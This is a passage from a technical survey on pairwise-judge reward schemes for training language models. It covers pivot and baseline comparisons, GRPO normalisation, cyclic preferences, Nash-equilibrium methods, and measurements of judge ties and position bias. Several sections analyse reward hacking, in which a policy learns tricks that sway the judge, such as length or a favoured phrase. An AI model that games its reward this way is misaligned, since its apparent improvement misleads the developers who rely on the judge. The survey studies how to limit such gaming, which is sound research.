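Progress is not always steady, however. In a random search over 200,000 combinations of qualities and policies, Yu found that the best responses temporarily lost probability in 3.2% of cases. In one case, a middling response already made up 68% of the policy's output. It beat the poor responses often enough to grow faster than the best ones, which the policy rarely produced.

Developers therefore need an outside comparison to tell whether training is working and when to stop. Wang and colleagues saved a copy of the policy every 100 steps, compared each copy's responses to 500 validation prompts with GPT-4o's, and kept the copy that did best. This check is only as reliable as its judge, but it can at least show a decline.

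### One sibling as the opponent

Comparing every pair takes a lot of computation because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size. *Writing-Zero* (2025), on training models for creative writing, instead draws one response at random from the group and compares all the others with it. This response is often called the pivot. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method for stories, giving +1 to responses that beat the pivot and −1 to those that lose.

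| Group size | Comparisons, all pairs | Comparisons, one pivot |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 7 |
| 16 | 120 | 15 |
| 64 | 2,016 | 63 |

*ArenaRL* (2026), which tests several cheaper kinds of tournament, treats the all-pairs ranking as the standard against which to measure them.

If every sibling is equally likely to be the pivot, the pivot method's reward is an unbiased estimate of a response's all-pairs win rate, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. For example, a response that would beat six of its seven siblings gets +1 six times out of seven on average. In any single group, though, it gets either +1 or −1, depending on which sibling is the pivot.

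The pivot is least useful when it is the best or worst response in its group, because the other responses then all lose or all win, and the comparisons can't be used to rank them against each other. This happens in a quarter of groups of eight. A formula that subtracts the mean then gives the other seven the same advantage, so the policy can't learn which of them are better. Using +1 and −1 directly as advantages is worse in such a group, because when the pivot is the best response, the policy becomes less likely to repeat even the second-best.

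A pivot near the top or bottom of the ranking can still produce an update, but a distorted one. Suppose the pivot is the second best of eight responses. Among the other seven, one wins and six lose, and GRPO gives the winner +2.45 and each loser −0.41. The third-best response is therefore discouraged as much as the worst. A pivot in the middle gives a more useful split, but still only two levels of reward. On average, a random pivot separates only one third of the remaining pairs, because that is the chance that a third response ranks between two others.

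Aggarwal and colleagues reduce this problem by having the judge score both responses in each comparison, so two responses on the same side of the pivot can get different rewards. The pivot's own reward is its average score over all its comparisons. An unusually good pivot may still lower every other response's scores, but subtracting the mean removes any shift that affects them all equally. In their experiments, comparing all pairs still gave better results than using a pivot.

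*Reasoning Arena* (2026) reduces the risk of an unlucky draw by using three opponents. As each response is finished, the judge compares it with the best, the worst and the median of those already finished. A group of 64 would need about 190 comparisons, roughly a tenth of the number needed to compare every pair.

Comparing all pairs less often may also be better than giving each attempt fewer opponents. In Yu's control tasks, each attempt consists of many steps, and the judge can compare attempts at any of them. On a simulated running task, comparing all pairs at every tenth step used about 10% of the full number of comparisons and kept 99% of the final performance. Giving each attempt one random opponent at every step used about 15% and kept 81%. On the easier spacecraft task, the two methods hardly differed. For a language model, the equivalent might be to train on fewer prompts and compare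 all pairs on each, although Yu did not test that.

### A fixed baseline runs out of signal

With a fixed baseline, a response's reward no longer depends on the other responses in its group. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If the policy beats the baseline on a prompt with probability p, the variance of this reward is

$$\operatorname{Var}(r)=p\,(1-p).$$

The variance is largest, at 0.25, when the policy and the baseline are evenly matched. It falls to 0.09 when the policy wins 90% of the time and to 0.01 when it wins 99%. The comparison is then a two-point scale on which almost every response gets the top score, and whole groups tie as often as they do with a saturated pointwise judge.

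Dividing by the standard deviation only partly compensates. For pass-or-fail rewards, the average size of an advantage is proportional to √(p(1−p)), where p is the win rate (*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, 2026). At win rates of 0.1 and 0.9, it is therefore 60% of its value at 0.5.

A stronger baseline delays saturation but can leave the policy with little to learn from at the start. Suppose that the baseline is the best of n samples from the starting policy, and that the judge ranks all responses consistently. The chance that a new group of G responses loses every comparison is

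$$P(\text{all lose})=\frac{n}{n+G},$$

because the best of all n+G responses is equally likely to be any of them. With a single stored sample and a group of eight, this is 11%, and there is an equal chance that all eight win. With the best of 30 samples, 79% of groups begin with eight losses.

A soft reward records how likely the response is to win, which avoids exact ties, but it still saturates. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, ask a judge whether the response is better than the baseline and use the probability it assigns to "yes". They repeat the question with the two texts swapped and average the results, so a response identical to the baseline gets exactly 0.5. If each text has a Bradley-Terry score, the soft reward is r = 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the response's lead over the baseline. A small difference in lead changes the reward in proportion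 to the slope of this curve, r(1−r). When two responses lead by about five points, a small difference between them has only 3% of the effect it would have if both were level with the baseline. The spread of the rewards shrinks by the same factor, and their variance by its square.

Xu and colleagues used such a reward with baselines that a separate reward model had picked from several samples. Results improved with stronger baselines up to the best of 30 samples, then worsened slightly, perhaps because the reward model's highest scores were unreliable. Using a single random sample as the baseline gave worse results than using the worst of five, which they attribute to the random sample's uneven quality from prompt to prompt.

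### Saturation as protection against reward hacking

Xu and colleagues regard this saturation as useful. Once the policy clearly beats the baseline on a prompt, further gains add almost no reward, so training does little to make the policy keep exaggerating features that the judge scores highly. Most of the learning then comes from prompts on which the two texts are closely matched. In support, they show that how much one update can change the policy, measured by KL divergence, has an approximate upper bound proportional to the average squared advantage, so smaller advantages lower the bound.

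The argument holds for the kind of training they used, PPO (proximal policy optimization), which estimates the expected reward with a separate model and does not divide by each group's standard deviation. In GRPO, the average squared advantage is 1 in every group whose rewards are not all equal, no matter how close together they are, so the bound does not change.

A small example shows how completely the division can undo the protection. On one prompt, four responses have leads of −1, 0, 0 and 1 over the baseline. On another, where the policy is far ahead, the leads are 4, 5, 5 and 6.

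| | Evenly matched prompt | Prompt already won |
|---|---|---|
| Soft rewards | 0.269, 0.500, 0.500, 0.731 | 0.982, 0.993, 0.993, 0.998 |
| Advantages without division | −0.23, 0, 0, +0.23 | −0.010, +0.002, +0.002, +0.006 |
| Advantages with division | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 | −1.65, +0.31, +0.31, +1.04 |

The division lets both prompts contribute full-size advantages, whereas the second would otherwise contribute very little. For large leads, the reward is close to 1 − e^(−d), so adding the same amount to every lead multiplies all the differences between rewards by the same factor. The division removes that factor, so the advantages stay nearly the same as the policy's lead grows. Only the small constant in the denominator eventually weakens the update. A constant of 0.0001 halves the advantages in this example at a lead of about nine points.

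The next table gives the strength of an update relative to one on an evenly matched prompt, assuming the responses in each group differ only slightly in quality.

| Average lead | Chance of winning | Either reward, no division | Win-or-lose reward, with division | Soft reward, with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.79 | 0.89 | about 1 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.18 | 0.43 | about 1 |
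| 5 | 99% | 0.03 | 0.16 | about 1 |

Win-or-lose rewards keep some of the protection, mainly because more and more groups tie, while soft rewards keep almost none. With only two responses per prompt, the protection is lost entirely, because dividing by the group's standard deviation then preserves only the sign of the difference between their rewards, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch would do less damage, because it leaves the relative sizes of the updates on different prompts unchanged.

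Wang and colleagues similarly found that multiplying their win counts by anything from 0.05 to 0.5 made little difference. Results got worse when the multiplier exceeded 1, which they attribute to amplified noise and unstable normalization. But if the win count is the only reward, the division cancels any constant multiplier. A better explanation may be that some of their training also included a separate reward for correct formatting, which a large multiplier on the win count would outweigh.

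Even without the division, saturation offers limited protection against reward hacking. The reward saturates when the judge rates the policy as the clear winner, whether the policy won by improving or by learning a trick. It is also most sensitive to small differences on closely matched prompts, where a trick that sways the judge is most useful. Saturation can therefore limit how far the policy takes a trick, but it does little to stop the policy from learning it, and it slows genuine improvement just as much. Xu and colleagues report less reward hacking than with ordinary PPO, but they changed both the judge and the reward, so their comparison cannot show how much of the benefit came from saturation.

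### A baseline that stays or one that moves

A fixed baseline gives the policy a stable objective. Apart from noise in the judge, the same response gets the same reward at step 100 and step 1,000, so the average reward tracks the policy's progress as measured by the judge. With a win-or-lose reward, however, the policy only has to beat the baseline. A response that barely beats it gets the same reward as one that is far better, and the training signal weakens as more responses win.

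Comparing each response with several baselines of different quality gives a finer-grained score than comparing it with one. Wang and colleagues count how many stored responses from a reference model each new response beats. They present this as a way to save comparisons in large groups, but their main experiments compared eight new responses with eight stored ones, which takes 64 comparisons. Comparing the eight siblings with one another would take 28. Once the policy's responses beat all the stored ones, they also all get the same score, so the reward no longer distinguishes between them.

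Siblings improve with the policy, so they never become too easy to beat. But this also makes a response's reward depend on when the policy writes it. The same answer may beat 80% of its siblings early in training but only 30% later.

Wang and colleagues argue that this moving target makes training unstable. They split the gradient of the objective into one part from improving the responses and another from improving their opponents. When the responses and opponents come from the same policy, the overall win rate is always one half, so the two parts cancel exactly. Training makes progress only because the algorithm leaves out the second part and treats the opponents as fixed during each step.

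Whether the moving target causes problems depends on the judge's preferences. If they follow a single scale of quality, a better response does better against any opponent, so replacing the opponents changes the size of each update but not which responses are better. If the preferences are cyclic (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A), replacing the opponents can change which response has the higher win rate.

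Training against siblings also keeps making full-sized updates after the responses stop differing in any way that matters, and the judge's remaining preferences determine those updates. It therefore needs an external stopping rule, whereas training against a fixed baseline without the division slows down by itself.

A compromise is to keep a baseline for a while and then replace it with a response from the current policy. The objective stays stable between replacements, and replacing the baseline when the policy wins 80% of comparisons raises the variance of a win-or-lose reward from 0.16 back to about 0.25. But if the policy has been winning through a trick, the new baseline will probably contain the trick too, and the policy may need a more extreme version of it to win again.

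## Theory: what training converges to when preferences run in circles

Suppose a judge prefers response A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 0.9. No response is best, so the result of training depends on what each response is compared against.

A judge can produce such a circle if it weighs different things in different pairs, such as choosing A over B for accuracy, B over C for clarity and C over A for detail. A judge can also learn a circle from people whose individual preferences are consistent, if it learns from all of them together. If a third of people rank the responses A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. When the three preferences are equally strong, two thirds is the most that consistent people can produce, because any one ranking agrees with at most two of the three. A circle in which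 each preference holds with probability 0.9 therefore requires a judge that is itself inconsistent.

No absolute score can reproduce a circle, whether or not it follows the Bradley-Terry model. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that if the preferences contain no exact ties and no circles, a reward model can put every pair in the majority's order. They also prove that every longer circle contains a circle of three.

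### A different winner for each baseline

With a fixed baseline, a response's expected reward is its chance of beating that baseline.

| Baseline | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | Training picks | Which loses 90% of the time to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | C | B |
| B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | A | C |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | B | A |

Each run ends with a steady policy and a 90% win rate, but the training curve doesn't show that another response would beat that policy just as often.

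Replacing the baseline with the latest winner doesn't help. With B as the baseline, the policy learns A. With A as the new baseline it learns C, and with C it learns B. Each round looks like progress, but after three rounds the policy produces the original baseline.

### Misleading baselines without a circle

A fixed baseline can pick the wrong response even when the preferences have a clear order. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.6, A beats D with probability 0.7, and B beats D with probability 0.9. The order is A, then B, then D. But if D is the baseline, B earns 0.9 and A earns 0.7, so training picks B.

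This could happen if D is accurate but dull, B is lively and A is more accurate than either. B's liveliness stands out most against D, while the judge slightly prefers A to B when comparing them directly. The Bradley-Terry model rules this out. If B beats D 90% of the time and A beats D 70% of the time, the model implies that A beats B only 21% of the time.

Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, report what may be a real example of the pattern seen with A, B and D. They trained copies of a small language model by several methods and had a judge compare the results. One copy beat the starting model in 71.9% of comparisons and another in 72.9%, yet the first copy won 52.7% of the direct comparisons between the two. They describe this as non-transitive, but it involves no circle, since both copies beat the starting model. The differences are also small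 enough that chance could explain them.

### Siblings as opponents

Against siblings, as Yu showed, a response's expected reward is its chance of beating a fresh response from the current policy:

$$r(y)=\sum_{y'}\pi(y')\,P(y \text{ beats } y').$$

The policy is in effect playing against itself, so researchers call this self-play. The theory usually assumes an update that multiplies each response's probability by a factor depending on its reward,

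$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta\, r_t(y)},$$

where η is the step size.

If one response beats every other more than half the time, self-play finds it. The overall winner's reward stays above the constant average of 0.5 as long as the policy still writes anything else. With small steps, its share therefore grows until nothing else is left. (A plain gradient step changes rare responses more slowly, which would explain why Yu found cases in which the best responses temporarily lost probability.)

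In the example with A, B and D, A gets a higher reward than B whenever D makes up less than a third of the policy's output. A policy that starts by writing mostly D will at first shift toward B faster than toward A. But A and B both become more common relative to D, so D's share falls below a third and A eventually overtakes B.

In the circle, let a, b and c be the shares of the three responses. Their rewards are

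$$r_A=0.5+0.4(b-c),\qquad r_B=0.5+0.4(c-a),\qquad r_C=0.5+0.4(a-b).$$

| Shares of A, B, C | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 20%, 60%, 20% | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| one third each | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When A is common, C earns the most reward because it beats A. As C spreads, B earns the most, and then A again. With very small steps, the product of the three shares, abc, stays constant, so the policy follows a closed loop around the even mixture. Each response's share averages one third over a full loop, but the policy never settles at the even mixture.

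Steps of ordinary size each shrink the product a little and widen the loop. The policy then writes almost only one response for a long period before switching to the next. GRPO adds another disturbance because a group of eight cannot contain three responses in equal numbers. Even when the policy is equally likely to write each response, some have higher win rates by chance, and GRPO's division magnifies the differences.

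### The Nash equilibrium as a target

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, propose aiming for the even mixture itself. They treat judging as a game in which two policies answer the same prompt and each tries to win the comparison. The target is the policy with the best worst-case win rate,

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi').$$

This is the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing policy alone. Because the game is symmetric, π* wins at least half of its comparisons against any policy. In the circle, every response wins exactly half the time against the even mixture, but a policy that always writes A can lose 90% of the time.

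The idea is older than language models. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026), a study of voting rules, calls the same solution "maximal lotteries". *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) defines an aligned policy as one that no competitor beats in this sense.

If one response beats all the others, the equilibrium policy always produces that response, even if some of the others form a circle. In one example from Liu, Long and colleagues, three responses form a circle, but a fourth beats each of them with probability 0.51 to 0.53, so the policy always produces the fourth. They prove that, without ties, the policy settles on one response only when that response beats all the others. Otherwise it mixes at least three.

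The reward can also be a transformation of the win probability. According to *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025), the equilibrium still picks an overall winner, if there is one, as long as every loss gets a lower reward than a tie and every win gets at least the same reward as a tie.

In practice, both players also pay a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model μ, at a price τ. Munos and colleagues prove that the game then has exactly one equilibrium. The penalty also weakens the guarantee:

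$$P(\pi^* \text{ beats } \pi)\;\ge\;\tfrac12+\tau\,\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|\mu)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\mu)\big].$$

The equilibrium can therefore lose more than half its comparisons to a policy that has moved further from the starting model.

### Nash-MD

Nash-MD, the algorithm that Munos and colleagues introduce, repeats a short sequence. First it forms an opponent by blending the current policy with the starting model:

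$$\tilde\pi_t(y)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\mu(y)^{\eta\tau}.$$

The blend stays close to the current policy, with some of its probability shifted back towards what the starting model would have written. The judge then compares responses with samples from the blend, and each response's reward is its chance of winning. Finally, the algorithm applies the multiplicative update to the blend, so the policy gives up a little of its earlier movement at every step:

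$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\tilde\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta\,P(y\text{ beats }\tilde\pi_t)}.$$

If the policy in the circle example writes A, B and C 60%, 20% and 20% of the time and the starting model writes them equally often, then η = 1 and τ = 0.1 give a blend of 57%, 21% and 21%. Against this blend, A earns 0.50, B 0.36 and C 0.64, so the new policy's shares are 57%, 18% and 25%. The policy still shifts towards C, as in plain self-play, but the blend has also pulled it towards equal shares.

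With a suitable schedule of shrinking steps, the last policy itself converges to the equilibrium of the game with the KL penalty. After T steps, its KL distance from the equilibrium is at most

$$\frac{8}{\tau^2\,(T+1)}.$$

Cutting the penalty to a tenth makes this bound a hundred times looser. But convergence of the last policy matters a lot for language models, because using an average of past policies would mean storing many large models and picking one at random for each response.

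For neural networks, Munos and colleagues use a simpler version called Nash-MD-PG, which samples one response from the policy and one from a blend of the policy and the starting model. The developer chooses the starting model's weight in the blend, from 0, which gives self-play, to 1, where the policy always competes with the starting model. A weight of 1 resembles training against a fixed baseline, except that the opponent's responses are freshly sampled.

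### Self-play methods

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) shows that one policy is enough to find the equilibrium. Two policies that start out identical and follow the same rule receive the same rewards and stay identical, so the second is unnecessary. Training two policies against each other also takes more memory and tends to be unstable. The paper's method, SPO (self-play preference optimization), rewards each attempt with its win rate against other attempts from the same policy.

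The theorem covers only the average of all the policies produced during training. Over T training iterations, the average's shortfall from the equilibrium usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, or roughly 1/T when one option beats all others by a clear margin. The theorem doesn't cover the practical version, which keeps only the policy that does best on validation data. When preferences run in a circle, which policy does best would again depend on the opponent.

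One of their simulations shows the orbit with a four-legged robot walking on a flat surface. Each final position loses to positions in the slice of directions just ahead of it. The equilibrium spreads the robot evenly over all directions at a distance from the centre. During training, the robot's final position moved in full circles. Its average over training matched the equilibrium, but each individual policy favoured some directions.

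*Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng et al., 2024) adapts self-play to large batches. In each round, the current policy writes several responses to every prompt and a judge compares them. Training then uses only the pairs with a large difference in quality and makes the preferred response in each pair more probable relative to the other. This replaces many small reinforcement-learning steps with ordinary training on a fixed set of pairs.

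Here too, the convergence proof applies to the average. Rosset and colleagues also show that each round can improve on the one before, but with circular preferences these improvements can continue forever, as when C replaces A, B replaces C and A replaces B.

### Extragradient methods

Zhou and colleagues stop the orbit by looking one step ahead. Their method, EGPO, first makes a trial update using win rates against the current policy. It then measures win rates against the trial policy and uses them to make the real update from the original starting point. If A is common, the trial update moves towards C. B does slightly better against the trial policy than against the current one, so the real update turns towards B sooner and takes the policy inside the loop.

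In the game with a KL penalty, the distance between the latest policy and the equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor at each step. With a weak enough penalty, the policy also gets as close as desired to the equilibrium of the original game. Random errors in the measured win rates do not slow convergence, but they leave the policy with a final error that depends on their variance.

The next table shows how one step changes the policy's distance from the even mixture when the policy is already close to it. The table assumes the 0.9 circle, a starting model that writes all three responses equally often, and η = 1. This η is larger than the proof for EGPO allows, but it makes the differences easy to see.

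| Method | No KL penalty | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | +2.6% | +1.7% | −7.1% |
| Nash-MD | +2.6% | +1.6% | −7.6% |
| EGPO | −2.6% | −3.6% | −12.8% |

Nash-MD is barely better than self-play with the same penalty, so nearly all the inward movement in this example comes from the pull towards the starting model. EGPO is the only one of the three that moves inwards when the penalty is weak or absent. However, each EGPO step needs two rounds of judging, and at τ = 0.1 two steps of Nash-MD would move slightly further inwards than one step of EGPO. Zhou and colleagues also found that EGPO's advantage was largest at the smallest penalty they simulated.

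A related method reaches the original equilibrium without any penalty. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that the method's last policy converges at a constant rate, after an initial phase, whenever some equilibrium uses every possible response. That condition holds in the three-response circle but seems unlikely to hold for a language model, because most of its possible outputs are nonsense that loses to any sensible answer.

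All these results are easier to state for three responses than to achieve with a real model, because a real model sees only the responses it samples. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that standard iterative methods can need exponentially more data as the KL penalty weakens, because the policy may not try enough different responses. The paper proposes adding deliberate exploration, which removes the exponential growth in the data needed.

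### Comparisons with scalar rewards

Equilibrium methods show their clearest advantage in simulations built to contain circular preferences. Swamy and colleagues combined three groups of simulated judges. Each group's preferences were consistent, but their combined preferences over three options were circular. SPO came very close to the equilibrium across a range of group sizes. Training with a reward model typically ended with a policy that always chose one option, even though the researchers kept updating the reward model throughout.

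On simulated control tasks where a true score determined every preference, SPO matched or beat the reward model. When some preferences were reversed at random, SPO did about as well on some tasks and noticeably worse on others. A reward model averages out some of the errors because it learns from many comparisons at once, whereas SPO uses each verdict directly.

Munos and colleagues compared the approaches on a language task, writing summaries of online posts. A separate model, PaLM 2 Large, judged the results.

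| Training method | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against the policy trained with a scalar reward |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward | 99.0% | – |
| Self-play | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| Nash-MD-PG, weight 0.125 on the starting model | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| Always competing with the starting model | 94.3% | 14.8% |

The policy trained only to beat the starting model beat it less often than the other policies did, probably because its reward had saturated and the little left to gain no longer outweighed the KL penalty. The gap between this policy and the scalar-reward policy was far larger when the two were compared directly than when each was compared with the starting model.

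The advantage of Nash-MD-PG over the scalar reward is harder to interpret. Munos and colleagues warn that the comparison isn't fair, because the two approaches used different learned judges and the methods were not carefully tuned. The advantage may also have had nothing to do with circular preferences. The best Nash-MD-PG policy beat every other policy in the test, so there was a consistent overall winner among whole policies.

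Later language-model results don't separate the causes any better. Rosset and colleagues raised a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot benchmark, from 7% to 33%. GPT-4 was the judge during training, but it also supplied some of the responses the model learned from. Zhou and colleagues found that EGPO beat the starting model in 77% of comparisons, while Nash-MD beat it in 73%, but they used the same judge to provide the training signal, select the best checkpoints and score the result. They did not include a scalar reward in the comparison.

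### Bad tails and moving anchors

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach by replacing the average win rate with a risk measure that gives more weight to the opponents against which a response does badly. An equilibrium based only on average win rates doesn't distinguish a response that always beats half its opponents and always loses to the rest from one that is evenly matched with all of them. If the KL penalty is strong enough relative to this change in the objective, an extragradient method's last policy still converges.

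They tested the idea on safety training and counted a response as a win only if the judge preferred it and it was safer. On the worst eighth of 100 random prompts, the best risk-sensitive policy won 37% of comparisons, compared with 27% for a policy trained the same way on average win rates. Both figures varied by about ten points, and some risk settings did slightly worse than the ordinary method on the prompts with the most severe safety problems.

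Among the policies trained on average win rates, the one from the extragradient method did about as well on random prompts as the one from simple self-play with a KL penalty, and did worse on the three other prompt sets. The method's theoretical advantage did not show up in this test.

*Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies self-play to image generation. Its update keeps the new policy close to both the original model and the previous policy. Weighting the two equally gave the best overall results on the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. The method won 78.5% of comparisons with the original model, averaged over five automatic scorers, while a version anchored only to the original model won 74.8%. Munos and colleagues had also found that a mixture worked best, with a weight between 0.125 and 0.375 on the starting model, but they used the mixture as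 the opponent.

The gain in image quality probably did not come from handling circular preferences. Hu and colleagues ranked each set of eight images by average position under the five scorers, and a single ranking cannot contain a circle. A better explanation is that the moving anchor let the policy get further from the original model without becoming unstable. The same scorers also evaluated the final images, so some of the gain may come from the policy adapting to them.

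### What an equilibrium inherits from its judge

A policy at equilibrium may answer the same question differently each time. Liu, Long and colleagues present this as a benefit, because a policy that always gives the majority's favourite response ignores everyone else. That argument is reasonable for a question of taste or opinion when the circular preferences come from a divided public. It is much weaker when they come from a single inconsistent judge, since the mixture then represents no group of people. For a factual question, mixing responses could give a fixed share of users a wrong answer.

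The shares can also depend heavily on small errors. Suppose that A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 0.9, and that A beats C with probability 0.55. A is the overall winner, and at equilibrium the model always writes it. If the judge instead prefers C to A with probability 0.55, a shift of only 0.1, the model writes A 47% of the time, C 47% and B 6%. If C is the explanation claiming that the Moon does not turn, nearly half of users receive it. Horwitz and colleagues point out that the equilibrium need not change smoothly with the preferences unless there is a KL penalty.

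A more basic objection, which applies even without circles, is that the guarantee of winning at least half of all comparisons covers only comparisons by the training judge. If that judge always prefers the longer response, its preferences are consistent, and the equilibrium is the longest response the policy can write. Munos and colleagues suggest that optimizing preferences directly could avoid reward hacking, but nothing in the definition of the equilibrium prevents it. If the judge prefers responses with some phrase to all others, those responses are the equilibrium, and a method that converges faster will find them sooner.

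The theory assumes that the probabilities of A beating B and of B beating A add up to one. This fails if the judge favours whichever response it reads first, but averaging the verdicts from both orders easily fixes the problem. Averaging doesn't remove a preference for longer responses or a confident tone, because that preference doesn't depend on the order. The KL penalty is the main protection against such errors within these methods.

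## Measurements: how judges behave in each format

Judges differ in whether their absolute scores tie and whether their pairwise comparisons form cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Researchers measure both by having judges evaluate stored responses, without training a policy. Most use public collections. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs of responses in which the better one is known. MT-Bench has six chatbots' answers to 80 questions and people's votes on those answers. JudgeBench has 350 difficult pairs of responses on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

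### How often absolute scores tie

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had judges score each response alone on a scale from 1 to 9. On RewardBench, GPT-4o's most likely score was the same for both responses in 17% of pairs, and Llama-3.1-8B's in 35%. Lengthening the scale to 99 points lowered Llama's tie rate to 24%, but GPT-4o's rose slightly to 20%, probably because it kept using the same few scores.

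Responses of equal quality should tie, and they do so far more often when judges score each one separately than when judges compare them directly. For *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues wrote 400 prompts that each combine a question with three formatting rules a program can check. GPT-4 produced responses that followed every rule, then rewrote them to sound more confident, wordier or more flattering. Four judges from the Llama and Qwen families had to assess only whether a response followed the rules. When they scored responses from 1 to 7, they gave the original and the rewrite the same score in 85% to 93% of cases. But when they compared the two directly, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although the instructions allowed ties.

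Sibling samples probably fall between these cases, since they come from one policy but can still differ in correctness.

Clustering also depends on how developers trained the judge. Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Score*, trained a pointwise judge of generated images on pairs with a known preference. At first they rewarded the judge more the further apart it scored the two images, and its scores drifted towards the ends of the scale. Such a judge separates good images from bad ones but may not separate good ones from each other. To counter this, they stopped increasing the reward once the gap between the scores reached a set margin.

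### Whether expected scores agree better with people

In 2023, the evaluation method G-Eval was already weighting each possible score by its probability to get an expected score. Wang, Zhang and Choi compared the expected score with the most likely score on 120 combinations of judge, prompt and data, and the expected score was more accurate in 92 of them. The table shows their results for pointwise judging without written reasoning, counting a tie as half right.

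| Judge | Data | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | RewardBench | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o | MT-Bench | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RewardBench | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MT-Bench | 71.9% | 81.5% |

Almost all of the gain comes from breaking ties. When GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on RewardBench, its expected scores picked the better response 72% of the time, whereas a tie counts as 50%. An extra 22 points on the 17% of pairs that tied adds 3.7 points overall, close to the actual gain of 4.0. For Llama, the same calculation gives 6.7 of the 7.1 points. The small differences that whole-number scores hide are therefore informative, but they point to the worse response in roughly three out of ten cases.

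Reasoning before scoring reduces the benefit of using expected scores, because the judge then tends to put most of its probability on one score. On RewardBench, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution was about 10% of the scale without reasoning and 4% with it. Dropping the reasoning raised the accuracy of expected scores by an average of 6.5 points across four judges, but by only 0.6 for GPT-4o, the strongest. Wang, Zhang and Choi tested only one reasoning prompt per format, and none of their judges was trained to reason at length, so the result may not hold for current judges.

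*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) checked whether a judge's scores agree with its own comparisons. With whole-number scores from 1 to 5, the two conflicted on 23% of pairs for Llama-3.1-70B, 28% for GPT-4o and 37% for Llama-3.2-3B. These figures count pairs where the scores tied but the comparison had a winner. Using a 100-point scale and averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, lowered the rate to 15% for Llama-3.1-70B and 23% for GPT-4o. A G-Eval-style calculation did nearly as well, so most of the improvement came from using the probabilities at all.

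The data in this test covered every score level equally, unlike the output of a trained policy, so whole-number scores would probably tie more often in training.

### How often the order decides a comparison

A pairwise judge's verdict can depend on which response comes first. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges, each on 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When the judges had to name a winner, swapping the order reversed the verdict on 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

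Other studies measure how strongly a judge leans towards one position overall. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and measured this lean as the distance between one position's win rate and 50%. It ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Stronger models generally leaned less, but Gemini 2.5 Flash leaned by 12.5 points, far more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. A judge with a small lean can still reverse its verdicts often when the answers swap positions, because reversals in opposite directions cancel out.

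The favoured position also varies. Judges most often favour the first response, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found the opposite in a test on summaries. Among the 908 pairs on which Claude Haiku 4.5 was inconsistent, it chose whichever text came second in both orders 794 times and whichever came first in both orders once. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was inconsistent on only 142 pairs and had a much weaker preference for the second position.

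A judge that changes its choice when the answers are swapped is not necessarily guessing. On JudgeBench, according to *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges chose the correct answer on 60% to 69% of the pairs where their choice was stable, but on only 47% to 51% of the others. The lower range is weak evidence of guessing, because a judge that changes its choice must be right in exactly one of the two orders. In *Tampered ML* (2026), judges chose between a sound design for a machine-learning study and a copy with a planted flaw. When Claude Opus 4.6 chose the sound design in only one order, its explanation for that choice identified the flaw in 92% of cases, so the model could find the flaw, but the order affected whether it acted on it.

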